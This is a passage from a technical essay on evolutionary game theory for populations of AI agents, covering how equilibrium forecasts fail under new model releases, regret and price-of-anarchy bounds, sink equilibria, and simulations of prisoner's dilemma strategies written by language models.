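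The running example is one of those exceptions, which *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (Hauert and McAvoy, 2024) calls coexistence games because the rare type always has the advantage. A newcomer in such a game settles into a mixture instead of quickly taking over or dying out. Wu and colleagues prove that the rate must then be below about e^(−N)/√N, which is 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ for a population of only 100.

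The exponent depends on the payoffs and on how strongly agents respond to them. In the running example, with the imitation rule that Wu and colleagues use and a response strength of 1, aggression takes a time of order e^(N/16) to disappear from the mixture by chance. The 16 comes from the potential 0.5x − x², introduced in the discussion of cycles, which is 1/16 higher at 25% aggression than at zero. The factor e^(N/16) is about 500 for 100 agents and about 10²⁷ for 1,000. Wu and colleagues add that the threshold returns to about 1/(N ln N) for every game if selection weakens in inverse proportion to population size, so the problem is worst when large populations respond strongly to payoffs.

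Ignoring the condition can give a completely wrong answer. In the running example, the potential is 9/16 higher at the mixture than in a population of only aggressive agents, so chance eliminates restraint far less often than it eliminates aggression. The rare-newcomer formula therefore predicts practically no aggression. But a large population that occasionally receives a new aggressive agent spends nearly all its time with about 25% of its agents aggressive.

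Even where the assumption holds, the prediction is about the very long run. Gokhale and colleagues show that neutral takeovers happen once every 1/μ generations on average. With 1,000 agents and μ at one in a million, that is one takeover per million generations, and the long-run shares are averages over many takeovers. Black, Traulsen and Galla (2012), in *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics*, note that many arguments in biology focus on such stationary distributions. The mixing time is how long a population takes to get close to its stationary distribution. For AI versions, that could easily be longer than the life of every version in the analysis.

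At one serious release every seven weeks, six or seven more AI versions appear during a 46-week takeover. If releases came at random, seven weeks apart on average, there would still be a 63% chance (1 − 1/e) of another release during a takeover that lasted only seven weeks. For that chance to be 10%, the takeover would have to finish in about five days.

Overlap between versions can allow changes that would be ruled out if new versions arrived one at a time. Gokhale and colleagues study changes that are harmful separately but beneficial together. When new types appear rarely, the harmful intermediate type has to take over the whole population before the second change arises, which can take extremely long. When they appear more often, the second change can arise within a small minority that already has the first, so the intermediate type never has to take over. Similarly, an agent version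 that announces its intentions before a conflict might lose by doing so until a second version can read the announcements. If both are in use at the same time, they could spread together even though the first could never have taken over alone.

Overlap also changes what the population looks like at any moment. In the marketplace of trusting, exploiting and checking agents, rare newcomers would lead to long spells with only one type, with each type holding the market a third of the time on average. If newcomers overlap and wins outweigh losses, the marketplace stays near an even mixture. Exploiting agents have an average share of a third in both cases, but a trusting newcomer would sometimes enter a market full of exploiters only when newcomers are rare. Neutral strategies show a similar switch. For two strategies in a population of N agents, *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations*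 finds mostly single-strategy populations when the rate of newcomers is below 1/(N + 2), or about one per generation, and populations centred on an even mix when it is above.

Where new versions come from matters as well as how many arrive. Hauert and McAvoy distinguish models in which any individual may switch type at random from models in which new types arise through errors in reproduction, so more of them come from successful types. AI development looks closer to the second kind, because developers tend to build on versions that did well. New versions are then likely to resemble the current leaders, and forecasters who test an equilibrium only against random alternatives may be testing it against the wrong ones.

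### Following a moving equilibrium

A release can also move an equilibrium without adding a strategy. In the running example, the equilibrium share of aggression is the prize divided by the cost of losing a fight. If new versions recover from failed jobs more easily, so that the cost falls from 4 to about 3.6, the equilibrium share rises from 25% to 28%. The population then starts moving toward 28%, but the next release may arrive before it gets there.

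Suppose the equilibrium jumps by J in the same direction every T units of time, and the gap between population and equilibrium shrinks at rate k in between. Let G be the gap just after a jump. By the next jump it has shrunk to G e^(−kT), and the jump adds J. Once the pattern repeats,

G = G e^(−kT) + J, so G = J/(1 − e^(−kT)).

Averaging the shrinking gap over the interval gives

mean lag = G(1 − e^(−kT))/(kT) = J/(kT).

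If time is measured in months of version selection, k is 0.375. If a release raises the equilibrium by three percentage points every seven weeks, T is 1.6 months, kT is 0.6, and the population lags the equilibrium by five points on average. The gap is 6.6 points just after a release and 3.6 just before the next one.

The lag is easier to interpret in months than in percentage points. The equilibrium rises by about 1.9 points a month, so a population that lags by five points is where the equilibrium was 2.7 months ago. This delay equals the relaxation time, regardless of the size of the jumps. A forecaster would therefore do better to compute the equilibrium of the game one relaxation time earlier than that of the current game.

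This correction works only for a steady trend. If each release is equally likely to raise or lower the equilibrium by three points, the average lag is zero, so the forecast has no systematic error. The population still doesn't settle, and its typical (root-mean-square) gap from the equilibrium is J/√(2kT), or 2.7 points.

An analyst who can estimate two rates can also bound the gap without knowing the pattern of releases, even if the population never reaches equilibrium. If the equilibrium never moves faster than v per unit of time, and the gap would otherwise always shrink at a rate of at least k, the gap ends up no larger than v/k. At that size, the population moves towards the equilibrium at least as fast as the equilibrium can move away.

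The bound requires a pull towards the equilibrium from everywhere the population is likely to be, so it doesn't apply when the population is on its way to one of several equilibria. In the Stag Hunt discussed earlier, hunting a hare pays 3, and stag hunting spreads if more than 60% of the population hunts stags. If 65% hunt stags at the start, the forecast is that everyone will end up hunting stags. If a new version then raises the payoff for hunting a hare to 3.6, the boundary moves to 72%. Under the original replicator dynamics, the population takes 0.8 units of time to get from 65% to 72%. Stag hunting dies out if the new version arrives before then, and the original forecast is correct if it arrives later.

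The same release can therefore have no effect on the final outcome or reverse it, depending on when it arrives. It wouldn't have affected a population that had already settled at 100% stag hunters.

### When a newcomer breaks an ESS

An ESS resists invasion by strategies from a given set, and new versions can enlarge that set. Retired versions could also enlarge it if they return, and a test against only the versions now in use could miss them. Anthropic, for example, keeps the weights of its retired models and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

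The first-come convention mentioned earlier, which Maynard Smith called "Bourgeois", is one strategy that can break the 25% mixture. Suppose a new version follows it in the running example, while the other two types ignore the order of arrival. Each agent arrives first in half of its encounters.

| Payoff to | against aggressive | against restrained | against convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| aggressive | −1.5 | 1 | −0.25 |
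| restrained | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| convention | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Against the 25% mixture, a convention follower earns 0.375, the same as everyone else. The equilibrium condition for an ESS therefore still holds, but the stability condition fails because the mixture earns only 0.125 against the convention, while the convention earns 0.5 against itself. The convention is an ESS because both other types earn less than 0.5 against it.

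The new version gains nothing from its convention until it meets another follower. If a share b of the population follows it, its payoff exceeds the average of the aggressive and restrained payoffs by 0.5b. As long as the other two types adjust quickly enough to earn equal payoffs, the replicator dynamics gives

db/dt = 0.5b²(1 − b).

At b = 1%, the growth rate is only about 0.005 per unit of time. The time to go from b₀ to b follows by integration:

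2[1/b₀ − 1/b + ln(b/(1 − b)) − ln(b₀/(1 − b₀))].

From 1% to half the population, this comes to 205 units. Tracking all three shares numerically adds about three units, because the aggressive agents disappear slightly too slowly near the end.

| Share following the convention | Time since it was at 1% |
|---|---|
| 2% | 101 |
| 5% | 163 |
| 10% | 185 |
| 50% | 208 |
| 99% | 227 |

Almost half of that time passes while the convention grows from 1% to 2%. The old forecast of behaviour also remains accurate during this slow phase, because convention followers, who are aggressive half the time, displace aggressive and restrained agents in proportions that keep the overall rate of aggressive moves close to 25%. By the end, that rate is 50%, but nobody fights because one agent in each pair always yields. Everyone earns 0.5, a third more than in the old equilibrium.

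The 25% forecast is therefore accurate for about 185 units of time but wrong in the long run. If a unit is a month of version selection, 185 units is more than 15 years, far longer than any version in the table of withdrawals stayed in use. If a unit is a day, it is about six months, and the forecast could fail while a single version is still in use.

Most of the delay comes from the convention starting at 1%. If a vendor shipped it as the default to 10% of the population, the convention would skip the first 185 units and reach half the population in fewer than 25. It would also spread faster if its followers met each other more often than they would by chance, perhaps because one company's agents mostly deal with each other. If an extra fifth of followers' encounters were with each other, they would have an advantage of 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.025 from the start, and the convention would grow from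 1% to half the population in about 90 units.

Chance might eliminate the convention first. Suppose that ten of 1,000 agents follow it and that random copying replaces each agent about once per unit of time. The convention has roughly a one-in-eight chance of surviving the first 100 units. If it survives, random copying has usually raised its share well above 2%, so it takes over sooner than the table indicates.

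Rival releases could block it for longer. A second developer might ship the opposite convention, in which the latecomer takes the resource. When followers of different conventions meet, both are aggressive half the time and both are restrained the other half, so each earns −0.5 on average. If c is the share that follows the second convention, followers of the first earn 0.5(b − c) more than the average of the aggressive and restrained payoffs. If the two conventions started with equal shares, neither would have an advantage, and the old 25% forecast would hold until one of them pulled ahead.

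## Predictions that hold without convergence

Large update steps, outdated payoffs, cyclic games and new model releases can each keep a population away from equilibrium for as long as the agents are in use. Some predictions about averages, total cost or the disappearance of a strategy still hold, because they don't require the population to settle.

### The average population state

The averaging result of Hofbauer and Sigmund has a short proof. Under the replicator dynamics, the logarithm of each strategy's share changes at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. For any two strategies i and j, subtracting one rate from the other gives

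d/dt ln(x_i/x_j) = u_i(x) − u_j(x).

Integrating both sides over a period T and dividing by T turns the right side into the difference between the two strategies' average payoffs. If no share ever falls below some fixed level δ, ln(x_i/x_j) stays between −ln(1/δ) and ln(1/δ), so the left side is at most 2 ln(1/δ)/T and shrinks towards zero as T grows. All strategies therefore earn the same average payoff over a long period. When agents meet at random in pairs, payoffs are linear in the shares, so a strategy's average payoff equals its payoff against the average population state. That state therefore satisfies the equilibrium conditions.

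Under exponential weights with step size η, each update changes ln(x_i/x_j) by η(u_i − u_j). After n updates, the same proof works with ηn in place of T, however large η is.

At a step size of 6.86, the share of aggressive agents in the game of aggressive and restrained agents ends up alternating between 5% and 45%. Over n updates of this cycle, the average share is within 20/n percentage points of the 25% equilibrium, so after ten updates the equilibrium predicts the average to within two percentage points. The equilibrium is much less accurate at predicting what an operator would pay for.

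| | Equilibrium | Cycle, average | Cycle, at 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive share | 25% | 25% | 45% |
| Encounters between two aggressive agents | 6.25% | 10.25% | 20.25% |
| Average payoff | 0.375 | 0.295 | 0.095 |

If a share x of agents is aggressive, two aggressive agents meet in x² of encounters. The average of x² is the square of the average x plus the variance of x. Here the variance is 0.2² = 4%, which raises the average clash rate from 6.25% to 10.25%. An operator who planned for the equilibrium rate would see 64% more clashes than expected on average, and more than three times the expected rate at the peak.

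Neither state in the cycle is close to an approximate equilibrium. If every agent mixes the two actions in the same proportions as the population, an agent at 5% aggression earns 0.495 but could earn 0.875 by always being aggressive, a gain of 0.38. At 45% aggression, it earns 0.095 but could earn 0.275 by always showing restraint, a gain of 0.18. The gain of 0.4 given earlier applies to agents of fixed types.

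The extra clashes show up in the agents' regret, which is how much more an agent would have earned with the best single fixed strategy in hindsight. Over the cycle, always being aggressive and always being restrained both earn 0.375 on average, so agents that mix like the population have a regret of 0.375 − 0.295 = 0.08 per encounter. More generally, if regret per encounter is at most r, agents earn at least what constant restraint would have earned, minus r. With x̄ for the average aggressive share, this means

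0.5 − 2 × (clash rate) ≥ 0.5(1 − x̄) − r, so clash rate ≤ x̄/4 + r/2.

For the cycle, the bound is 6.25% + 4%, which equals the clash rate above. The bound holds whether the population settles, cycles or behaves chaotically, and an operator could estimate both x̄ and r from logs.

Slow updating keeps regret low in every game. Under the replicator dynamics, a strategy's total advantage over the population average up to time T equals the change in the logarithm of its share. A share can't exceed one, so this total is never more than ln(1/x_i(0)), where x_i(0) is the strategy's initial share. If 40% of agents are restrained at the start, the total payoff from constant restraint can never exceed the population average's total by more than 0.92. *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) cites a similar constant limit on total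 regret for follow-the-regularized-leader, a broad family of continuous-time learning rules that includes the replicator dynamics.

The result on average shares has stricter conditions. Payoffs must be linear in the shares, which fails if, for example, a service runs smoothly up to a threshold and then stalls. Payoffs must also stay fixed, with some exceptions. In the running example, the prize can change over time as long as the loss from a fight stays at 4. The average aggressive share then approaches the average of the changing equilibria.

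In the marketplace of trusting, exploiting and checking agents, each type's average share over time never settles when losses outweigh wins, but it stays within limits. With L = 2 and W = 1, each spell of near-dominance lasts twice as long as the one before. By the end of a checking spell, checking agents have therefore dominated for 4/7 of the elapsed time, exploiting agents for 2/7 and trusting agents for 1/7. Each type's average keeps moving between 1/7 (14%) and 4/7 (57%).

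*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) reviews results for two-player games under fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the other's entire past play. If play follows a stable cycle through four strategy combinations, its time average converges to a Nash equilibrium. If the cycle is longer and the game has an equilibrium that uses every strategy, the time average does not converge.

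### Averages when agents forget

The spells in the marketplace get longer because agents need more and more time to outweigh their accumulated experience. Agents that give more weight to recent experience switch sooner, so successive cycles can take the same time and average play can settle. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2009), in *Learning in games with unstable equilibria*, showed that the average often settles in such games even while strategies and beliefs keep cycling. They predict that it settles at the TASP, the time average of the Shapley polygon.

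The TASP can differ sharply from the equilibrium. It does in one of the two games that Cason and colleagues used to test it, both of which include an extra strategy called "Dumb". *Cyclic motions in Dekel-Scotchmer Game Experiments* (2013), a reanalysis of that experiment, lists the payoffs. A tie pays 60 and a win pays 150 in the stable game, while a tie pays 90 and a win pays 120 in the unstable game. In both games, a loss pays nothing, Dumb earns 90 against each of the other three strategies, and those strategies earn 20 against Dumb.

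In both versions, the only Nash equilibrium has half the players choosing Dumb. In the unstable version, a win earns 30 more than a tie and a loss earns 90 less, so play spirals away from the equilibrium. Once the cycle is wide enough, whichever of the three original strategies is currently best earns at least as much as Dumb. The TASP therefore puts no weight on Dumb.

Cason and colleagues found that players chose Dumb less often, and strayed further from equilibrium, in the unstable game with high payoffs. This supports the direction of the prediction, but comparing treatments only weakly tests the exact prediction of zero. *A Simple Test of Learning Theory* reports contrary evidence from people who played one of two three-strategy games in fixed pairs. Their average play stayed close to equilibrium in every treatment, despite strong cycles. Fixed pairs may behave differently from a population,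 since each player faces one opponent who is also adapting to them.

Later work suggests that the error can have a consistent direction in markets. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2020), in *An Experimental Investigation of Price Dispersion and Cycles*, studied a pricing game whose equilibrium is a spread of prices. Overall, prices were close to that spread when theory predicted a stable equilibrium, but skewed higher when it predicted an unstable one. A forecast of what customers would pay based on the unstable equilibrium would have been too low.

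### Strategies that disappear

A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy, or some fixed mixture of others, earns more in every population state. Suppose strategy j always earns at least m more than strategy i. The first equation of this section then shows that ln(x_i/x_j) falls at a rate of at least m, so

x_i(T)/x_j(T) ≤ e^(−mT) × x_i(0)/x_j(0).

A dominated strategy dies out however the rest of the population changes. For example, ordinary aggression dominates an aggressive strategy that wastes 0.1 units of payoff in every encounter. Under the replicator dynamics, the wasteful strategy's share relative to ordinary aggression halves every 6.9 units of time. Under exponential weights with a step size of 6.86, it halves at every update, even while the population alternates between low and high aggression. The same holds when agents update on old payoffs, because the wasteful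 strategy earned less in the earlier population too.

The prediction that a dominated strategy will disappear still holds after new releases, as long as they don't give that strategy an opponent against which it does well. As dominated strategies disappear, others can become dominated. *Preference graphs* (2025) notes that in games where repeated elimination leaves a single outcome, the replicator dynamics converges to it.

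The reproduction rule, which multiplies each share by one plus the step size times the payoff, can fail to eliminate a dominated strategy. An example is the marketplace with W = 1.1 and L = 1, plus agents that insure every deal. Insured agents earn 0.02 against everyone, and the other types earn 0.03 against them. An even mixture of the three original types earns 0.033 against each original type and 0.03 against insured agents, so it dominates insurance. The replicator dynamics and exponential weights both eliminate the insured agents.

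Under the reproduction rule with a step size of 0.5, insured agents survive. In a population that is almost entirely trusting, trusting agents multiply by 1, exploiting agents by 1.55, checking agents by 0.5 and insured agents by 1.01. The factors for the three original types average 1.017, but successive growth factors multiply, and the geometric mean of 1, 1.55 and 0.5 is only 0.92. Without insured agents, the population would spiral outward and spend more and more of its time made up almost entirely of one type. Insured agents grow whichever of the three types dominates, so their share can't fall permanently to zero. Dekel and Scotchmer gave a similar example in 1992, and the laboratory games with Dumb follow its design.

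Luck can also let a dominated strategy survive. In the Harmony game of Roca and colleagues, strategy 2 earns less against every opponent, yet it takes over when a single pairing decides who reproduces. Experimentation has a milder effect. If each agent switches to a random one of four types at a rate of 0.01, a type that earns 0.1 less than average persists at about 2% of the population. If even a few such agents could do serious harm, a safety team would care more about that share than about selection working against them.

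### Sets of outcomes that recur

An analyst who can't predict which state a population will reach may still be able to identify which outcomes can keep recurring. A preference graph has one node for each combination of pure strategies, and an arrow from one combination to another if a single player can make the change and do at least as well. A sink equilibrium is a set of nodes that players can move between along arrows but cannot leave. Every game has at least one, and a strict Nash equilibrium in pure strategies is a sink equilibrium with a single node.

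The graph treats the players as distinct, so it suits separate populations, such as one company's buying agents and another's selling agents, better than one anonymous pool. Suppose two such populations play the running example against each other. If both are aggressive, either gains by becoming restrained, and if both are restrained, either gains by becoming aggressive. The arrows therefore lead to two sink equilibria, each with one population aggressive and the other restrained. The 25% mixture is still a Nash equilibrium for both populations, but the arrows do not lead to it.

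Hakim, Milionis and colleagues (2024), in *Swim till You Sink*, show how to calculate the chance of ending in each sink by turning the graph into a random walk, in which players follow each arrow with a probability proportional to the gain. Suppose the second population loses 2 in a lost fight instead of 4. When both populations are aggressive, the first gains 1.5 by yielding and the second gains 0.5, so the first yields with probability 75%. The second population, which loses less in a fight, is therefore three times as likely as the first to end up with the resource. If both start restrained, each gains 0.5 by becoming aggressive, so they are equally likely to end up with it.

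Ties complicate the calculation. A move that leaves the player's payoff unchanged should be possible but very slow, so Hakim and colleagues give it a probability ε that shrinks to zero. Some groups of nodes have only such moves leading out of them. The algorithm works as follows:

- Merge each sink equilibrium into a single end point.
- Find the groups that players can leave only through ties. The walk stays in such a group long enough to forget where it entered, so replace the group with one node, whose exits depend on how much time the walk spends at each node inside.
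- Repeat until no such group remains, delete the leftover ties, and solve a system of linear equations for the chance of reaching each end point.

This handles starts where every player uses a pure strategy. For mixed starts, Hakim and colleagues sampled starting points and simulated noisy replicator dynamics from each. They tested random games with up to 12 players or 12 strategies per player, and ran everything on a laptop.

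Finding the sink equilibria themselves takes time almost proportional to the size of the payoff table. That is fast for a few players, but 30 agents with two strategies each have about a billion combinations of strategies. Hakim and colleagues also show that the task is intractable in general for games with a compact description, such as those in which each player's payoff depends only on a few neighbours. An analyst would have to group agents by version or role before using the method on a large deployment.

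Sink equilibria also don't fully predict where learning leads. Every attractor of the replicator dynamics contains at least one sink equilibrium, but Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, disproved the conjecture that sink equilibria and attractors match one to one. One of their games has two sink equilibria but only one attractor. Their counterexamples rely on a point inside a sink equilibrium from which players can gain by moving towards mixtures that the graph does not include. The population can then visit states outside the sink, so a list of sinks may omit states that an operator should prepare for.

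The sizes of the payoffs can also matter, not just their order. Abbadi and colleagues give a three-player game with a set of combinations that no player has a reason to leave, yet learning that starts arbitrarily close to the corresponding mixed strategies can drift away from them. For a broad class of learning rules, they also rule out any long-run outcome whose pure combinations a player could profitably leave. An analyst who knows only how agents rank their options can therefore exclude some forecasts more confidently than they can assert others.

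Biggar and Papadimitriou prove a firmer positive result for simple cycles. If a sink equilibrium is a single cycle, it attracts the replicator dynamics whatever the sizes of the payoffs. They also give a fast test of whether a particular cycle is stable, and the answer is the same for the replicator dynamics as for players who always move towards a best response. Payoffs on a cycle can be far from those at equilibrium, and are sometimes much higher. In a family of games they credit to Kleinberg and colleagues, payoffs on the cycle can be arbitrarily higher than at the Nash equilibrium.

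The graph sometimes predicts almost nothing. If two populations play the marketplace game against each other, arrows connect all nine combinations, and the only sink equilibrium contains all of them. Abbadi and colleagues show that learning has no smaller attractor in such a case, so a more precise prediction would need something other than a set of attracting states.

### Games that almost have a potential

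Real payoffs will rarely have an exact potential, a quantity that rises whenever an agent gains by switching strategies. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2013) developed the idea that a weaker conclusion still holds when payoffs are close to having one.

Let δ be the largest difference between what an agent gains from a switch and how much the potential rises. Suppose agents revise one at a time and switch only for gains above δ. Every switch then raises the potential. A finite game has finitely many combinations of strategies, so the switching must stop, and it stops where no agent can gain more than δ. This is an approximate equilibrium, and the approximation is better the closer the game is to a potential game.

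Agents that chase smaller gains may keep changing strategies, but slow updating still limits how unequal their payoffs remain. Under the replicator dynamics, the potential rises whenever the standard deviation of payoffs across agents exceeds δ/2. The standard deviation therefore can't stay above δ/2 by any fixed margin indefinitely. A strategy that almost no agents use could still have a higher payoff, since it barely affects the standard deviation.

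In the running example, suppose aggression's true advantage differs from 0.5 − 2x by up to 0.1, and the difference changes unpredictably as developers update their agents. Aggression still gains share whenever x is below 20% and loses share whenever it is above 30%. So x ends up between 20% and 30% and stays there, though it may never settle on one value. To make this forecast, an analyst only needs to know how large the errors can get.

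The method requires slow updating. A step size of 6.86 sends the running example into the cycle between 5% and 45%, even though the game has an exact potential. The method is also of little use in games with strong circular payoffs. In the marketplace with W = L = 1, the two sums of payoffs that should be equal are −3 and 3. They differ by 6 and contain six payoffs in total, so making them equal would require changing at least one payoff by at least 1, the value of a win.

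### Losses when agents come and go

Regret also limits how much a changing population can lose in total. The standard measure is the price of anarchy, the ratio between the total cost at the worst equilibrium and the lowest possible total cost. Many bounds on it use a property called smoothness. A game is smooth, with constants λ and μ below, if for any current state s and any alternative s*,

sum over players of cost(player switches to its part of s*, others stay at s) ≤ λ × cost(s*) + μ × cost(s).

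Let s* be the state with the lowest total cost. Suppose that in any state s, the costs players would face by each switching alone to their part of s* add up to at most λ times the total cost of s* plus μ times the total cost of s, with μ below 1. If no player would have had a lower average cost over time by always playing its part of s*, the average total cost is at most λ/(1 − μ) times the minimum. This bound holds even if play never settles. When players share routes whose delays rise linearly with traffic, λ is 5/3 and μ is 1/3, so the average cost is at most 2.5 times the minimum.

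This reasoning assumes a fixed set of players. *Learning and Efficiency in Games with Dynamic Population* (Lykouris, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) extends it to games in which, after every round, each player leaves with probability p and is replaced by an arbitrary newcomer, so a player stays for 1/p rounds on average. The extension requires the game to be smooth and the players to have low regret over every sufficiently long stretch of rounds, not just over the whole history. It also requires a nearly optimal solution that changes little when one player is replaced, because players can't learn their parts in a solution if those parts keep changing.

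Foster, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Learning in Games*, obtained the same type of guarantee with simpler learning rules and faster turnover. Apart from constants, they show that

average cost ≤ [λρ/(1 − μ − ε)] × average lowest possible cost, provided that p ≤ ε²γ/(κ ln(dT)).

Here ρ measures how far the stable solution is from the optimum (1 if it is optimal), ε is the extra loss the analyst accepts, and γ is the smallest loss any player incurs per round, on a scale where the largest is 1. Replacing one player changes the stable solution for κ players on average. Each player has d actions, and the game lasts T rounds. The corresponding limit from Lykouris and colleagues has γ² in place of γ.

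With ε = γ = 0.1, κ = 2 and dT = 10 million, the limit on p is 0.001/(2 × 16.1), or about 3 in 100,000 per round. The earlier limit would be 3 in a million. For the routing game with an optimal stable solution, the factor in the bound rises from 2.5 to about 2.9. The guarantee is therefore a loose upper limit on losses, since a shared service could meet it with almost three times its lowest possible delay.

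A round is one interaction, such as a single auction or data packet, because each interaction gives the players new information to learn from. A replacement rate of 3 in 100,000 per round is therefore less low than it sounds. At this rate, an agent takes part in about 32,000 rounds before it is replaced.

| One round every | Average stay at the limit |
|---|---|
| second | 9 hours |
| minute | 22 days |
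| day | 88 years |

An agent that interacts every minute could therefore be replaced every seven weeks without breaking the condition, but an agent that makes only one important decision a day could not. Replacing a whole fleet at once is not necessarily worse than replacing its members separately, because the proof by Foster and colleagues depends on the total number of changes in the stable solution, not their timing. But the bound covers only the long-run average, so it does not limit how bad the first hours after a release might be.

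The constants that these figures leave out can be enormous. Lykouris and colleagues give explicit constants for auctions in which each bidder wants one item. If ε is 0.1, the lowest item value is 0.1, there are 100 possible bids, and the constant in the learning rule is set to their upper limit of 2, the theorem allows each bidder to be replaced about once in three billion rounds, or about 94 years at one auction per second. The proof doesn't aim for the best constant, and real markets may tolerate far more turnover, but an analyst can't treat 3 in 100,000 as a safe replacement rate. The theorems are more useful for showing how the tolerable rate changes. In these auctions, for example, it does not fall as the number of bidders grows.

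The guarantees for changing populations also assume that after each round, agents learn what every alternative action would have earned. A deployed agent usually sees only the result of its own action. Foster and colleagues prove a guarantee for that case when the set of players is fixed, but their bounds under turnover require the fuller information. Before relying on such a bound, an operator would have to check that the agents' regret is low in practice, including soon after each replacement.

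## Equilibrium forecasts in simulated populations of language-model agents

Simulations give a first check on how long an equilibrium forecast stays accurate. Usually, language models write strategies or play a game directly, researchers record each type's payoff against every other type, and an update rule shifts the population towards the types with higher payoffs. Repeating the simulation with newer models, larger groups or more time shows whether the original forecast would still have been accurate.

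### The same game with newer models

Willis, Du, Leibo and Luck (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then ran simulations to see which kind would take over. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the procedure with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

For each prompt, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in plain language, which a model from the same company then turned into programs. The simulated population has only 12 agents. Each agent has one of the three attitudes and picks a random strategy of that kind for each 1,000-round match. Agents reproduce one at a time, with a probability proportional to their payoff, until one attitude has taken over. Zúñiga Bolívar ran this process 500 times for each condition.

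Cooperative agents took over in 53% of runs for both ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Mini with the plain default prompt and four agents of each attitude at the start. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive, aggressive agents took over in 66% of runs with ChatGPT-4o's strategies but only 22% with GPT-5.4 Mini's. A forecast for GPT-5.4 Mini based on the older model would have matched the first result but predicted three times as many aggressive takeovers as occurred in the second.

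The table shows how often aggression took over from the aggressive-majority start. The "disguised" prompt presents the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation. Under "self-refined", the model criticises and rewrites its own strategy. With noise, each move has a 10% chance of turning into its opposite.

| Model | Default | Disguised | Self-refined | Default with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
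| ChatGPT-4o | 66% | 35% | 49% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22% | 46% | 28% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 41% | 50% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 32% | 59% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 65% | 56% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 60% | 62% | 63% |

If all attitudes earned the same payoff, aggression would take over in 67% of runs, because each of the 12 agents would be equally likely to be the ancestor of the final population. The results for ChatGPT-4o's default strategies were therefore close to what chance alone would produce.

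GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies lost because they defected too often to score well, so the fall to 22% doesn't mean that the newer model writes gentler strategies. They defected almost all the time, even against each other. Mutual defection gives each player 1 point per round in this game, while mutual cooperation gives 3. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies averaged about 1.05 points per round, compared with 1.81 for ChatGPT-4o's.

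Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the company behind a model predicts the outcome better than the model's generation does. The results from balanced starts mostly support this. With self-refined strategies, for example, aggression took over in 4% to 27% of runs across the four new models, while the larger of the two changes between generations was 15 percentage points. The results from starts with an aggressive majority support it less. Without noise, the new models differ by at most 34 points under any one prompt, but the change from ChatGPT-4o to GPT-5.4 Mini is 44 points under the default prompt.

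The comparison between companies also has a confounder, which Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges. Each company's own model converted the strategies into code, so differences between companies could partly be due to differences in coding. The two Google models also differ considerably from each other.

The prompt and noise had larger effects in the table than company or generation. Changing the prompt from default to self-refined raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's figure from 12% to 59%, and adding noise instead raised it to 60%. A vendor could therefore overturn the forecast by editing a version's default instructions. Noise probably matters so much because cooperative strategies often depend on reading the opponent's moves, and an accidental defection looks the same as a deliberate one.

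### Payoffs carry over better than percentages

With the default prompt and no noise, cooperative agents earned more than aggressive agents against opponents of every attitude in all four new models. Aggression is therefore strictly dominated, and the replicator dynamics would eliminate it from any starting population that includes cooperative agents. In the simulations, however, aggression took over in 12% to 36% of the runs that started with an aggressive majority.

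Chance in a tiny population is enough to explain this. Suppose that Claude Sonnet 4.6's neutral agents earn the same as its cooperative ones, which is roughly true. If i of the 12 agents are aggressive, let r(i) be the average payoff of the other agents divided by that of the aggressive ones. The standard formula for the chance that aggression takes over from eight agents is

[1 + r(1) + r(1)r(2) + … + r(1)…r(7)] / [1 + r(1) + r(1)r(2) + … + r(1)…r(11)].

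Here r(i) rises from about 1.5 to 1.75 as aggressive agents become more common, and the formula gives 13%, close to the simulation's 12%. From a balanced start, the formula gives just under 2%, and the simulation 2%.

With 120 agents in the same proportions and the same payoffs, the probability of an aggressive takeover is less than one in a billion. The 12% figure therefore applies to a population of 12 agents. An analyst forecasting a larger population should take the payoffs from the study and recompute the outcome.

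The payoffs depend on which strategies a model happened to write. Zúñiga Bolívar generated only one set of strategies for each model and prompt, so the 500 runs measure random variation in the simulation but not in how the strategies were written. An early version of the paper accidentally used incomplete sets for Gemini 3.1 Pro, one with 21 strategies and another with seven, instead of 75. Completing the seven-strategy set changed the most common outcome from neutral to cooperative.

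Evidence from other games makes it harder to treat cooperativeness as a fixed trait of a company's models. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that Payne and Alloui-Cros also found Gemini models aggressive and OpenAI models cooperative in evolutionary tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the chance of a match ending varied. But in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o, in a game where agents choose whether to donate to others. The game and the model generation both differ between the studies, so we can't tell which explains the change in OpenAI's ranking. Each population in Vallinder and Hughes's study used a single model, so the results do not show what would happen in a market where several compete.

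### Group size and selection strength

Willis and colleagues simulated a much larger population of 512 users. Each user chooses a model and an attitude for their agent, and users tend to copy others who are more successful. The agents play three games in groups of four or 64. In the public goods game, the group doubles all contributions and shares the proceeds equally. In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes. In the common pool game, agents harvest a resource that collapses if they take it too quickly.

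A February 2026 version of the paper offered users six models and two attitudes, exploitative and collective. In groups of 64, exploitative Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most common type at the end of all 100 runs of the public goods and collective risk games, and of 98 of 100 runs of the common pool game.

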